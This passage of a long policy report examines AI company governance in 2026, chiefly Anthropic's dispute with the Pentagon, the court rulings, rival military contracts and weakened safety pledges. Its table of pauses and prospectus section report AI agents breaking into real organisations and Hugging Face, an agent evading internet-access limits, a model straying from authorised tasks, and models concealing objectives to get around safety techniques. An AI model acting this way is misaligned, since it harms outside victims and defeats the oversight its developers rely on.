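| Meta's Muse agent, 2026 | Meta delayed the launch by five months | Restraint |
| DeepMind's independence, 2014–21 | Google kept control in spite of the promised ethics board | Reversal |
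| Google's AI Principles, 2018–25 | Google ruled out weapons and some surveillance, then removed the list | Both |

Restraint appears in six of the eight cases and reversal in five. Three of the six examples of restraint are from xAI, and all three came after Grok had already caused harm in public. The remaining three include Meta's decision to close its weights, which may have been partly commercial.

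Eight cases from three companies are too few to estimate how often a controlling owner protects the public. Reclassifying one or two would change the balance, and the table would omit a founder who quietly turned down a dangerous customer. The cases also can't show that a trust or a foundation would have done better, because nobody can rerun them under a different owner. In all eight, however, no director or shareholder overruled the person or company in control, as far as the public record shows. In some cases, people without a vote, including users, employees and foreign regulators, applied pressure before the company showed restraint.

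## What happened when the US government demanded that companies drop their limits?

The Pentagon could put far more pressure on an AI company than the users and foreign regulators who objected to Grok's images. It was a large customer, and the government it belonged to could drive away a supplier's other customers. In early 2026 it told Anthropic to drop its remaining limits on military use of Claude. Amodei refused, and President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, imposed penalties, which Anthropic fought in two courts. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side contested.

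### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

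For two years the Pentagon accepted these terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, so it would probably never find out if an officer broke the rules. It also could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

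In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", a contract term under which the supplier sets no limits beyond those in the law. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that AI had made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons decisions, where a mistake could be so grave. A better model could remove the objection to weapons, but it would strengthen the objection to surveillance.

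On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. This made a compromise harder, because an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted the secretary's own policy, and other suppliers could have asked for the same.

### The ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting in a statement that the government did not dispute. According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

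If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars or discourages the use of a supplier in defence work. Congress gave the Pentagon this power in 2010 because it feared that an adversary might sabotage military computer systems. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that officials had normally used the label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

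Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president make companies accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. It is uncertain whether the Act also lets him make a company sell on terms it has never offered anyone, which is different from making a factory fill the military's orders first.

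As Lin later pointed out, the two threats contradict each other. One implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use, and the other that it is essential to national security. The designation would make refusing expensive, whereas a valid order under the Defense Production Act would take the decision away from Amodei.

On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That week, however, Anthropic dropped a different commitment, the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development.

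At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave those that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell to the Pentagon and supply much of Anthropic's computing power.

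The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began cutting off Claude within days. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, yet the next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract. He wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin's court in San Francisco took up the challenges to the designation under the 2010 law, Trump's order, and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, took up the challenge to the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

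Lin suspended all three measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She relied mainly on the First Amendment, which forbids the government to punish people for what they say. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the penalties would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the penalties. The government then had to prove that it would have imposed them even without that speech.

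In Lin's view, concern about a supply-chain risk could not explain the government's actions, because the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for years and raised that risk only after the argument became public. Hegseth accused Anthropic in a post of "a master class in arrogance". Michael's email of 4 March also made little sense if he believed that the company was a threat. Lin concluded that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic.

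She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond. A hearing might have prevented a serious error. The whole written case for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The government no longer defended that claim in court. Finally, Lin held that the 2010 law covers sabotage by an adversary, and that Anthropic was not an adversary. She rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she accepted that the Pentagon may buy AI from whomever it likes.

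The Washington court deferred more to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of having judges manage military purchases during a war. Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* that one of the three judges, Karen Henderson, called the Pentagon's conduct a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

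On 25 September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao outvoted Henderson and upheld the designation, mainly because the 2018 law is worded more broadly. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, might interfere with a system. The majority could therefore agree that Anthropic meant no harm and still find that it posed a risk. Henderson thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

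The majority needed only to find Hegseth's conclusion reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence the majority relied on: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. Both points look weaker in Lin's account. She describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude, and says Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. She also says an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection. If these are the same incidents, the two courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same evidence.

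They also disagreed about motive. The Washington majority held that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public statements. It accepted that the Pentagon had skipped a procedure the law requires before a company loses its rights, but called this a harmless error.

For other suppliers, the Washington ruling may matter more than Lin's. It lets the Pentagon treat a safety restriction as a security risk in itself, whether the company writes it into the contract or trains it into the model. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling could expose other American suppliers to action under the 2018 law if their restrictions hinder the government. A start-up that hopes to sell to the military now has a reason not to adopt such limits.

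On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

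No decision had been reported by the beginning of December 2026, so for now Anthropic has a partial victory. Lin's injunction lets it sell to civilian agencies and work with defence contractors on projects that aren't for the Pentagon. The Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of what contractors supply to it.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic's documented losses are small for a company of its size. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts. Even if the Pentagon had spent all of the $200 million in its agreement with Anthropic, the money would have covered about five days of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing capacity. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being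 associated with it.

Anthropic's own estimates are much higher. It told Lin that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. But her injunction stopped most of the measures after four weeks. In November the company still spoke of billions in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has assessed that figure.

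The government argued that Anthropic could not have suffered much, because its revenue grew in the spring. Lin gave this little weight, since her injunction was protecting the company by then. Investors were evidently not deterred when Anthropic went public in November. The day after the shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic and its products were "definitely supply chain risks to the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. Freedom Bunker notes that the shares, which had closed at $97.17, were then trading at about $88. They had already dropped from a high of $115 the day before, so his remarks can't explain the whole fall and may not explain any of it.

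Anthropic could withstand the penalties for refusing because most of its customers were private businesses. The same penalties would be far more dangerous for a young company that sells mainly to the military. SpaceX also has much more to lose from a dispute with the government because of its federal contracts.

### What OpenAI, xAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government broke with Anthropic. Under the contract extracts OpenAI published, the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where the law or the Pentagon's policy required human control. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the contract within days to exclude intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

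OpenAI described its limits more simply in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance" and none "to direct autonomous weapons systems". On this description, OpenAI obtained the two limits for which the government punished Anthropic, as well as a third that excludes high-stakes automated decisions.

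The contract's wording makes its limits weaker than they sound. If a ban on autonomous weapons applies only where Pentagon policy requires human control, the Pentagon can narrow the ban by changing its policy. A ban on intentional surveillance does not settle whether an analyst may collect Americans' data while looking for something else. Anthropic's limits did not depend on the customer's policies in this way.

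OpenAI's arrangement may be easier to enforce, however. OpenAI said it would run the models on its own cloud service with its own safety filters, whereas Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its policy. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge, but outsiders cannot judge his claim without seeing how the filters handle real military requests.

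Less is public about the other companies. xAI reportedly agreed in February, before Hegseth's deadline, to let the military use Grok in classified systems for all lawful purposes. Google, which had dropped its pledge against weapons work a year earlier, reportedly signed a classified agreement in April for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly states that Google's models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto a lawful operation. Those terms would leave Google little to enforce.

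| Company | General standard | Mass domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own usage policy | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with exclusions | Excluded; the amendment covers intentional surveillance | Excluded; the first text tied this to law and Pentagon policy |
| Google (as reported) | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended | Not intended without human oversight |
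| xAI (as reported) | All lawful purposes | No published limit | No published limit |

The Pentagon found willing suppliers at once but took much longer to replace Claude. It used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, Freedom Bunker reports, citing CNBC. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September, more than six months after Hegseth's announcement, the Pentagon was still moving classified work to other models and expected to finish by October. Anthropic's refusal therefore took the Pentagon time and effort to work around. It is unclear whether the refusal prevented any surveillance or autonomous attacks, because the public does not know how the military uses the replacements.

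### Should a supplier have a say?

Hegseth's case against Anthropic was partly about democracy. He wrote that the president and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut the Pentagon's budget or forbid a weapon, but nobody outside Anthropic can vote Amodei out. People who like his two limits might object if another executive refused to let the army use his software to defend an ally, or withdrew it because he disliked the party in power.

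Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, adds the practical objection that uncertainty arises when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful military uses. Officers have to know before an operation starts that their tools will work. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to exceed a limit. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in operations, and what Michael described was an offer to make exceptions. But the offer illustrates his complaint, because only the company that wrote the limit could have waived it, perhaps in the middle of a battle.

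The two sides disagree about how broad the limits were. Michael said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Bans that broad would exclude much of what an army does and considerably strengthen the Pentagon's case. Lin mentions only mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, and says that Anthropic had agreed to drop most other restrictions. Michael may have been describing older terms.

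Anthropic's best reply is that existing laws do not yet cover everything AI can do. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, the two limits would have restricted little of what the Pentagon wanted to do. It could still have objected on principle, since accepting one supplier's clause encourages others to write their own.

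But the law Parnell relied on has large gaps. Officials usually need a warrant to demand someone's location history from a phone company, yet agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. An agency that searches this data by hand can follow only a limited number of people, and AI could remove that limit without anyone breaking the law. The main American restriction on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force. A defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. So "all lawful uses" lets the military set some of its own limits, even though Hegseth presented the term as leaving them to the law and the voters.

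Anthropic also replies that refusing to sell is different from giving orders. The Pentagon remained free to buy from OpenAI, and Amodei had offered to help with the move. Even Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he disputes whether it may sell a vital system with conditions attached. Conditions are common in software licences, and a buyer who dislikes them can go elsewhere. They become more troubling once an army depends on the product, as the slow replacement of Claude shows, because a supplier who then tightened the terms could do real damage. In this dispute, though, the two limits had been there from the beginning, and it was the Pentagon that wanted to change the terms.

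The democratic argument justifies the government buying from another company, and it gives Congress a good reason to settle these questions by law. OpenAI says it would support legislation on the highest-risk military uses. The argument does not justify Hegseth's attempt to stop every defence contractor from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, because no election or military need depended on that business.

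Defenders of Anthropic also face a trade-off. When one company refuses, the government can go to another, so the refusal takes little power from voters but also gives the public little protection. If all five companies had refused together, they might have kept the most capable AI out of mass surveillance for years, but they would also have come much closer to the private veto that Hegseth complained about.

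### What held, and what gave way

Amodei negotiated for Anthropic, met with Hegseth and issued the company's refusal. Lin's account of the undisputed facts mentions no board vote and no advice from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust may still have discussed the matter privately. Lin's case was about the government's conduct, so she had no need to ask how Anthropic reached its decision. Amodei did not formally need approval from either body, and the Trust could not yet have overruled him.

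According to the fragility argument, a government can break a refusal by pressuring one person. Amodei did not give way on the last two limits, even when the president threatened him with criminal consequences, and his company survived. But Anthropic had already given up most of its other restrictions. Months of ordinary negotiation won the Pentagon more concessions than the ultimatum did and drew far less attention, so the public refusal alone gives an exaggerated impression of how firmly Anthropic held to its original policy.

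The prediction that a rival will sell what one company refuses was more accurate, as OpenAI agreed to a contract within hours. The contract's terms still suggest that Anthropic's refusal had some effect on other companies, since OpenAI would have found it embarrassing to sign a contract with no limits after such a public dispute. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. That may have made their employers more careful about what they signed, but it did not stop either company from taking the work.

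Anthropic's unusual structure was no use against the government, because neither the Trust's special share nor the founders' votes could lift a government order. Lin's court lifted the order against Anthropic within a month of Trump's post. Her ruling protected Anthropic's right to speak and to continue doing business, but it did not protect Americans from surveillance or require the Pentagon to accept any limit. The Washington court then allowed the Pentagon to exclude a supplier because of its limits. Even when judges help a company stay in business after it refuses to drop its limits, they cannot make the next company refuse.

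Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have tested Amodei most severely. If the president had used the Act and the courts had upheld the order, Amodei could have complied, resigned or broken the law. The board and the Trust could have replaced him, but his successor would have faced the same order.

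## Have companies kept safety promises that cost them money?

In the same week that Anthropic refused to lift its last two limits for the Pentagon, it dropped a promise to stop developing models that it could not make safe. No government had asked it to drop the promise. Unlike Hegseth's demand, commercial pressure seldom comes with a deadline, and a company can give in to it by rewording a policy or turning down a budget request. One can detect such changes only by comparing the original promise with what the company did once keeping it became expensive.

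### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, another senior researcher, led the team.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total had tripled every year, for example, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two.

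The team apparently did not get even that much computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its share never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

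Chips were scarce, and any the team used were unavailable for training the next model or serving ChatGPT's customers. Managers seem to have broken the promise by turning down individual requests for chips, with no known board vote and no public announcement. Outsiders could not prove a breach, even though the promise included a number, because Fortune's sources were anonymous, OpenAI had never explained how it would measure the 20%, and only OpenAI could see the figures.

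### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, in April 2025. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause weakened OpenAI's promise, but the company is not known to have used it, and it has had no visible effect on a product.

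Several competitors had similar clauses, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve companies by the research organisation SaferAI. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 let it lower its safeguards if a less careful rival had already created the danger. Google DeepMind added a clause in 2025 that lets it justify a release by comparing the extra risk with the risk competitors' models already pose. Meta promised to stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so an equally dangerous model from another developer could free Meta from its promise.

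These clauses have a reasonable purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that fixed limits could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others go ahead with fewer safeguards.

But each company's standard then depends on the least careful of the others. Suppose, for illustration, that every new model may be 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on sale. After ten releases at that limit, the accepted risk would be 2.6 times what it was (1.1^10), although no single release raised it by more than 10%. OpenAI's condition would keep it slightly safer than its least careful rival, but OpenAI could still lower its standard as that rival lowered its own.

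xAI weakened its promises without giving a clear reason. In its draft framework of February 2025 it said what it "would" do, and in the final version that August it mostly said what it "may" do. It dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, along with specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking skill, Stelling and colleagues note.

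### Money from the Gulf

Amodei has long warned against giving autocracies power over AI. In 2024 Anthropic reportedly ruled out selling a block of its shares to Saudi buyers on national security grounds. In July 2025 WIRED published a leaked message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would now seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators" and said he was "not thrilled about it". He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was unfortunately a difficult principle for running a business. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without it Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with rivals, some of which were already taking Gulf money.

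Amodei distinguished between taking money and handing over control. He still opposed building the largest data centres in the region, where a government could seize them, and he wanted investors who would have no say in the company. He also saw that a fund might gain informal influence by suggesting it might invest more later. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026.

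Anthropic had never formally promised to refuse Gulf money, so taking it was a change of practice. It is still a clear example of a sincere leader using the mission to justify taking money he had misgivings about. He gave his reasons to employees, and the public learned of them through a leak. Nothing public suggests that the investors have influenced what Anthropic lets its customers do.

### The pledge to pause

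Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of May 2025 described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic issued a third version of the policy, which replaced that pledge with a promise to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay a dangerous model only if the company had a significant lead over its competitors.

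Anthropic gave three main reasons. If it paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Tests had proved too imprecise to show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. And the strongest protections, such as those against theft by a foreign state, would need help from governments that showed little interest in regulating AI. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

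Stelling and colleagues contrast this extensive public explanation with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. The first reason is also serious, since a pause that sends customers to a less careful company may prevent no harm. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and a promise to stop is most useful when a competitor is about to get ahead. The new condition may seldom apply, because none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the market lead for long, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

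As far as is known, the old pledge never made Anthropic stop training a model. Anthropic dropped it before it had caused any measurable loss, so the company was acting to avoid a loss it expected.

The rules at the time required Anthropic's board to approve changes to the policy and to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trustees could advise against the change but not veto it. No trustee is known to have objected. Anthropic was probably not yielding to the Pentagon, although the timing made it look that way. Hegseth had not complained about the pledge, and a rewrite of this size must have begun well before his ultimatum.

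### How the written promises score on governance

SaferAI's researchers finished scoring Anthropic's previous policy before the new one appeared. They measured each company's framework against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction and governance. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met in an exemplary way. Firm commitments scored higher than statements about what a company "may consider".

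The governance criteria cover six subjects:

- who makes decisions about risk, and by what procedure
- whether anyone has the job of advising and challenging managers
- internal and external audits
- oversight by the board
- the company's culture, including protection for employees who report problems
- what the company tells the public and governments

The table shows the five companies' results on three of the governance criteria and on one risk analysis criterion about stopping development.

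| Company | Overall | Governance | Executive risk officer | External audit | Board risk committee | Policy on halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less | 25% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less | 50% |

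Anthropic did well partly because it had a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approved training and release decisions, and because the Trust received reports on its models. OpenAI scored higher for board oversight because its Safety and Security Committee can reverse management's decisions. Even companies with better scores have gaps in their safeguards. For example, Anthropic's outside reviewers were to check whether it had followed its procedures, but not whether those procedures had kept anyone safe.

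The median governance score for the twelve companies was 20%, but a company that copied the best provision on every point would have scored 75%. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks, but the researchers suggest that AI companies could adopt risk committees and auditors like those at banks and power stations, which would make weak governance largely a choice.

The study assesses documents, so it cannot show whether companies follow them. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on a model's abilities and tests), although it had promised to share its evaluation results. A company can also score well for having a threshold that is far too high. Anthropic received the highest governance score of the twelve companies, but within three months of the study it dropped its pledge to pause, as its own rules allowed.

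### Models held back and training stopped

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld models and paused work. Anthropic described its summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*. Several pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds.

| When | What the company did | What had happened before |
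|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to selected organisations | The model had found and exploited serious flaws in widely used software |
| Summer | Anthropic halted external hacking evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests |
| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models close to release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
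| September | OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training had got around limits on its internet access |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests |

Anthropic restricted Mythos before anyone was known to have misused it. It gave the model to roughly fifty organisations so that they could repair their software first, and offered up to $100 million of free use. It gave up sales to everyone else, but perhaps fewer than it seems, because it may have been growing too fast to have the servers to offer a large new model to all its customers. The analyst Henry Blodget calculated that its revenue had grown by 88% in February alone, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). The restriction also brought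 Anthropic admiration and closer ties with some of the world's biggest companies.

The summer pauses came after harm to outsiders. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins on 30 July, although the tests went back to April. By then both companies had victims and might face lawsuits, so stopping was also in their own interest. The pauses therefore don't show whether executives were being careful or only feared the legal costs.

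No regulator is known to have ordered any of the pauses. Government scrutiny may still have influenced the later ones, since the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly already examining the industry, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in early September.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra after safety evaluations is better evidence of restraint. The company had been preparing to sell the model, which performed poorly in the evaluations according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). However, the decision came after two months of bad publicity, and OpenAI could still sell the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

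OpenAI's handling of that earlier model shows that a written promise can leave a company with a lot of discretion, because OpenAI both set the terms of its promise and judged whether it had met them. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a model with "Critical" abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level for hacking, and it began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI can fairly argue that it had met the condition, since in August it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, and it reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

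Executives seem to have made most of these decisions. The Trust reportedly encouraged the restriction on Mythos, and OpenAI's safety committee had previously asked for delays to other models. Neither company has said that its board or a committee ordered the summer and autumn pauses. These cases show that executives will sometimes stop work, especially after an accident, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone could have forced them to stop.

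The pauses with a known length lasted weeks, and a longer one would test a company much harder. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so the newest models probably brought in over $13 billion. If delaying their successors by three months cost Anthropic even a tenth of that, it would lose $1.3 billion and might permanently lose some customers.

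### The pledge on the day of the listing

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amodei published a message saying the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and take as long as it needed to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

As worded, Amodei's November message is stronger than the February policy because it doesn't depend on Anthropic being ahead of its rivals. It is also vaguer, because Amodei named no test that a model must pass and no one outside the company who must share his confidence. If Anthropic trained a risky model because a rival was close behind, it could defend itself by citing the February policy, but critics could object that the decision contradicted the November message.

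Anthropic had described the same subject differently to investors a few weeks earlier. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, as Amodei had promised in September, but it wants the rest of his plan for pacing AI to apply to the whole industry. It had taken a similar position in June, when it said the world should have "the option to slow" development. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, reported that statement alongside the company's new valuation of $965 billion.

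In the prospectus, Anthropic also explains why slowing down would hurt its business. It says that new models drive its revenue and that a company must release them in constant, overlapping succession to stay among the leaders, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. They point out that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace. Anthropic also concedes that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors that lack them. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, new models might even arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

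Lawyers write such passages to protect a company from lawsuits, so they list many things that may never happen. Anthropic's admission that safety could be costly does not prove that it will avoid the cost. The admission may even make it easier for Anthropic to delay a product, since investors who have read the warning have little reason to complain. Anthropic also argues in the prospectus that making AI safer requires making it more powerful, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. Someone who accepts that argument can describe almost any effort to speed up AI development as safety work.

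Amodei's promise to wait until he has confidence in a model also faces a technical difficulty. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they behave "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Less reliable tests would be a reason to wait longer, but they would also make it easier for a company in a hurry to call an ambiguous result good enough.

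Amodei wrote that the listing had strengthened Anthropic's finances and therefore its resolve. The offering raised about $79.4 billion, Hindustan Times reports, and a company with that much cash can survive a delay that would ruin a start-up. But since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, by Yeni Şafak's count, whether or not its business does well. The proceeds would cover less than a fifth of that. Its income is also easy to lose, because 83% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage and little came from regular subscriptions. Monthly growth had slowed to 4% by September, according to Blodget's figures in The Irish Times.

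Amodei wrote in the November message that Anthropic's staff would have to direct their talents to checking its systems "even more so" than before. According to Wang and Soni, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. If Anthropic publishes this figure again, calculated the same way, outsiders will be able to see whether the share has risen.

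## What could hold when a company's leaders do not?

In November 2026, Amodei promised to wait until Anthropic's models are safe, but nobody outside the company has a way to hold him to that promise. Legislators, inspectors, employees or a better company charter might provide one. Each of these checks can fail, usually because someone more powerful weakens it or because the people who run it never learn what the company has done.

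### State laws that hold companies to their own rules

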